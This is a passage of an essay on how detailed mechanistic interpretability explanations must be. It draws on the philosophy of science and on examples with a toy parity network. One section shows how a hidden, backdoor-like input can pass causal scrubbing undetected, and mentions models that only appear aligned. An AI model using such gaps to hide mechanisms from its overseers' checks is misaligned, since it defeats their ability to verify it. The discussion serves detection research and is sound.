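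People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for many layers at once. The proof moves through the network layer by layer, and the error bound at layer l is

ε_l = K_l · ε_{l−1} + (new error at layer l)

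where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 in every layer, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if none of them adds any error of its own. This is the problem of accumulating error again, and the bounds for whole models are still worthless, although those for single MLP layers are not.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof has a simple formula only for the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising the other features' contributions during training raised this share to 80% but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse.

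## How much detail different purposes require

Measures of specificity can rank some hypotheses, but they don't determine how specific a hypothesis needs to be. Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with explanations of brains and behaviour. Many hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism. Critics object that, on this view, more detail would always improve an explanation.

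### Details that make a difference

Carl Craver and David Kaplan, two philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation, deny that more details are always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver 2023) requires only that an explanation of how a system works reveal something about what is inside it.

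In their example, Anna's balloon pops because she heats it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Similarly, "one node computes parity" explains why the parity network output 1 on a particular input, but not how the network computes parity.

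Craver and Kaplan decide which details matter by asking why one thing happened rather than another. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, discuss a neuron whose electrical signal always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. Ideally, one would compare its mechanism with the most similar one that peaks higher, and list only the differences that also distinguish it from every other higher-peaking mechanism. The explanation can omit everything else, so it can be abstract and still complete. For example, a signal may pass between two groups of neurons because they are synchronised, regardless of how many neurons there are or how long their fibres are.

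A contrastive question about a network might be why the model that closes Python lists fails on long nested lists but not on short ones. The answer needs to include that an attention head averages the opening brackets instead of counting them, but it can leave out which weights produce the average.

However, a contrast does not determine how deep an explanation should go. If synchrony makes the difference, so do the processes that produce synchrony, and whatever produces those processes. Krickel and the philosopher Matej Kohár propose stopping where an intervention would produce the phenomenon with the least effort. This rule helps little with neural networks, because an experimenter can change any activation about equally easily.

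### Causes in proportion to their effects

The philosopher James Woodward proposes that an explanation should describe a cause in proportion to its effect, so that every change in the cause, as described, goes with a change in the effect. For a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, "the target was red" is a proportional explanation of a peck, while "the target was scarlet" is too specific because the pigeon would also peck at other shades of red.

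Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the result depends on the alternatives one considers. If the only alternative to scarlet is cyan, changing the colour always changes the behaviour, so "scarlet rather than cyan" is as proportional as "red rather than not red". If the description must instead cover every circumstance in which the pigeon might peck, the best explanation is that someone either showed the pigeon a red target, fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain electrically, which is so broad that it explains almost nothing.

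Tests on networks have the same problem. If a dataset contains only scarlet and cyan targets, no test on it can show whether a node encodes the exact shade or only whether the target is red.

In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) reformulates proportionality in reply to such criticisms and adds the idea of conditional irrelevance. Lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant if they make no further difference once the upper-level facts are fixed. In the parity network, if P is 1, the answer is the same whether the first two bits are 10 or 01. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* compares choosing a coarser description to lossy compression, which discards some information to make the rest easier to use. It also quotes a passage in which Woodward limits his claim to "many of the effects" that upper-level theories explain, so a detail that is irrelevant to one effect may matter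 for another.

Proportionality also addresses only one kind of coarseness. Franklin-Hall distinguishes describing a cause more finely, such as calling it scarlet rather than red, from describing the steps inside a system. Proportionality can show that a hypothesis attributes too much information to a node, but not whether "this block sorts the list" needs to be split into steps.

### Marr's levels

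The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers how its physical parts carry them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers already know a neural network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on computer chips. They place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level. It requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

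Vilas and colleagues argue that work at one level should guide work at the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, for example, but understood them better only after proposing the computational steps involved. Projects to map the brain's connections in as much detail as possible were less successful at explaining cognitive abilities.

Marr's levels do not determine how detailed an explanation should be. For example, versions of quicksort that choose the pivot differently all belong to the algorithmic level. Vilas and colleagues treat how much to abstract as a separate question from Marr's levels, and Siegel and Craver regard the right level for explaining how a system works as an open question.

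All three approaches leave the choice to depend partly on what someone wants to know. One can state this as a condition. Let C be the set of mechanisms that are compatible with a hypothesis and that the evidence has not ruled out, and let u(m) be what the user wants to know about a mechanism m. The hypothesis is specific enough if

u(m) = u(m′) for all m and m′ in C

or if the differences are too small to matter to the user. The four uses below differ in what u is.

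### Predicting behaviour on familiar inputs

Here u is the network's output on inputs like those in the test data. A hypothesis that describes only the outputs is specific enough if it describes them correctly, since every mechanism compatible with it gives the same outputs on these inputs. "One node computes parity" is as useful for this purpose as the true pairing. But the description must be correct for every common type of input, not just on average.

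A user can often just run the network on familiar inputs. Knowing the mechanism then helps mainly if it saves work, as in the compact proofs about networks that find the largest of four numbers.

### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

For new inputs, a hypothesis must distinguish between mechanisms that agree on the familiar inputs but not on the new ones. How much detail this takes depends on how the inputs will change. For example, the network that checks whether 1/a is less than 1/b agrees with a direct check of whether a is greater than b on its test data, but not on every new input:

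| New inputs | Do the two mechanisms agree? | Must the hypothesis mention reciprocals? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger positive numbers | Yes | No |
| Two negative numbers | Yes | No |
| One positive and one negative number | No | Yes |
| Pairs that include zero | No, because 1/0 is undefined | Yes |

"The network checks whether a is greater than b" is therefore specific enough for someone who will give the network two negative numbers, but not for someone who will give it one positive and one negative number. Neither user needs to know how the network calculates a reciprocal, unless that method fails on the new numbers.

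Work from 2025 gives some evidence that the right detail helps in practice. Gao and colleagues could predict their model's failure on long lists because they knew how the head measures nesting depth, not just that it does. Huang and colleagues also relied on variables located inside the models to make predictions about unfamiliar versions of a task. In both cases, the detail helped because it concerned something that changed between the old and new inputs.

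### Editing one behaviour without harming others

Someone editing a network needs to know how the edit will affect the target behaviour and every other behaviour worth keeping. A hypothesis about one behaviour, however detailed, usually covers only the effect on that behaviour.

Suppose the parity network has a second output, computed from P, that indicates whether the first two bits are equal. Reversing P changes both outputs, while reversing R changes only the parity. The hypothesis with the true pairing would get a perfect score for parity with or without the second output, so it does not show that editing P has a side effect. To predict the side effect, the editor needs to know what else uses P, but not how the network computes P.

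Someone editing a model also needs to know about backup components, because these can undo much of an edit's effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are disabled.

An intervention on a part can succeed even if the editor has misunderstood what the part does. Siegel and Craver give examples from neuroscience in which intervening on a brain region affects memory, though the region may have no role in it. Removing the region may impair memory because nearby tissue swells, and stimulating it may bring back memories because the activity spreads to its neighbours. Vilas and colleagues suggest that locating a fact in a language model did not help researchers edit it for a similar reason. The researchers may have misdescribed what the layers do because they had not worked out the steps that lead to the answer.

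### Ruling out a hidden harmful mechanism

A hypothesis used to rule out harmful mechanisms is specific enough only if no mechanism compatible with it is harmful. For this reason, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns about the most malicious implementation compatible with an interpretation.

Suppose the parity network receives a fifth bit, x₅, and computes

R = P ⊕ Q ⊕ x₅

In the test data x₅ is always 0, so the network gives the right parity of the first four bits on every input. Setting x₅ to 1 makes every answer wrong. The hypothesis with the true pairing treats x₅ as unimportant and still scores 100%, because causal scrubbing replaces x₅ only with values from the dataset, all of which are 0. Describing P and Q in more detail would not reveal the problem.

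One objection to the warning is that networks come from training, not from an adversary who picks the worst mechanism that fits the evidence. The worst mechanism may be very unlikely. Bayes' rule shows what this objection establishes:

odds of harm after the test = odds of harm before × P(pass if harmful) / P(pass if harmless)

If harmful and harmless networks are equally likely to pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who put the chance of a hidden mechanism at 0.1% before the test should still put it at 0.1% afterwards. They may have good reasons for the low figure, such as knowing how the network was trained, but the interpretation gives them no further reason. If half of the harmful networks and all of the harmless ones would pass, a pass halves the odds.

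The warning is therefore right about guarantees, and right that a pass can add little when the harmful mechanism would also have passed. It is too strong if it means that confidence in a network requires excluding every conceivable mechanism, and it doesn't imply that a hypothesis must describe every neuron. In the example, a researcher would need to show that only P and Q can affect R, either by reading the weights or by testing values of x₅ outside the dataset. The researcher could ignore any component that cannot affect the output, whatever it computes.

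Very few components of a large language model are so easy to exclude. This is unfortunate because finding hidden mechanisms is one of the main reasons to look inside models. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural training and testing are not robust against a model that only appears to be aligned. But they are also unsure whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

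### The dispute over noise

In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, two commenters disagree about whether an explanation must account for random interference between a network's features. One of them wants to explain a single number, such as a model's average performance on a validation set. A hypothesis could describe the main mechanism correctly but fail to reproduce the interference on each input. Comparing the outputs directly would then make the hypothesis look bad, although understanding the interference wouldn't help predict whether the mechanism will work on other data. This commenter would usually also ignore a heuristic that is active on some inputs but doesn't change the average.

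The other commenter regards a poor match on individual inputs as evidence that the hypothesis is inadequate. Suppose someone claims that a network uses only the sign of an activation, z. Doubling z should then leave every output unchanged. If the outputs change but the average loss does not, the network does use the size of z, and the claim is false. A leftover memorised circuit might add only harmless noise on familiar data but ruin performance on new data. A heuristic that contributes little now might become essential. Ignoring such components could also make a general solution look narrow, because circuits for rare exceptions barely affect the average loss on a narrow dataset.

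Interference can also grow when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same. Suppose two features interfere only when both are active, and each is independently active on 1% of inputs. They then interfere on one input in 10,000. In a new domain where each is independently active on half of the inputs, they interfere on one in four.

Showing that interference has little effect on average is enough to justify ignoring it on familiar data, but ignoring it on new data requires assuming that it will stay small and unrelated to anything important. That assumption is part of the hypothesis and needs its own test. This weakens the case for ignoring noise, because the person making that case hoped to use the explanation to predict performance on new data.

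### Judging interpretations by practical tasks

Some researchers prefer to judge an interpretation by whether it helps with a task rather than by its faithfulness. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at such tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. For example, researchers have tested whether features from sparse autoencoders help to make models forget information and to build classifiers that keep working when the data change.

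Practical tasks have the advantage of a clear standard of success. Researchers can check whether an edit removes the target behaviour and preserves the others, and can compare it with simpler methods. Practical tests also require no more detail than the task needs. If Shlegeris is right that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model, waiting for that level of faithfulness would postpone every practical use.

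The argument against practical tests is that a method can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as when a direction involving gender controlled the choice between "is" and "are". The pragmatic reply to non-uniqueness is that an explanation need only predict and control, but here too, success on one task supports the explanation only for similar tasks. The problem is worst for hidden mechanisms. Researchers can plant them and check whether a method finds them, but a network's own hidden mechanisms may be different, and nobody can score a search for those without knowing whether they exist.

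Whether to judge an explanation by its faithfulness or its usefulness therefore depends on the purpose. For editing, directly testing the edit and its side effects can give better evidence than a faithfulness score. Faithfulness and completeness matter more when the goal is to rule out a hidden mechanism, because the practical test is usually only a substitute for the real task.

### Simplicity, precision and falsifiability

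In *Evaluating Explanations* (May 2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness as one kind of fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that were unavailable when it was devised. Fruitfulness is one of several explanatory virtues, which they take as signs that an explanation is true. An explanation must at least be falsifiable, meaning that a test could contradict its predictions. The pass-through hypothesis does not meet this requirement in causal scrubbing.

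Precision is how narrowly an explanation limits the data one should expect if it is true. This is different from the precision of a feature label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the expected logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Accuracy uses the probability of the data actually observed. For the parity network, let the data again be the values of P, Q and R on all 16 inputs. If "R is the parity" treats P and Q as coin flips, it leaves two bits open on each input:

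| Hypothesis | Precision | Logarithm of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R is the parity | −32 bits | −32 bits |
| True pairing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| False pairing | 0 bits | Minus infinity |

Zero is the highest possible value in both columns. The two pairings are equally precise because each predicts an exact value every time, but the false pairing gives the real data a probability of zero. Precision therefore measures how specific a pairing's predictions are, whether or not they are true.

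Adding detail to a hypothesis usually makes it longer, so a more precise hypothesis tends to be less simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for the best available trade-offs, but say that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. Their framework also doesn't set how much of one virtue to give up for another. A user can give up precision about P and Q for a shorter hypothesis when making predictions on familiar inputs, but not when planning to edit P.

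The framework helps identify unsupported details. In a sparse autoencoder, some features help reconstruct the activations but barely affect what the model does next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these as free parameters, because changing them would not contradict the model's behaviour. If an explanation contains many such features, much of its detail does not help predict or control the model.

Results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that finer explanations help only when the added detail is true and relevant. SAGE's narrower feature labels worked better for writing text that activates a feature. But a broad theme was enough to trace Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to faulty training data, and the finer details in such descriptions are often false. Ruling out a hidden mechanism requires the most complete explanation of any use, and none of these results shows that a detailed explanation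 can do so in a large model.
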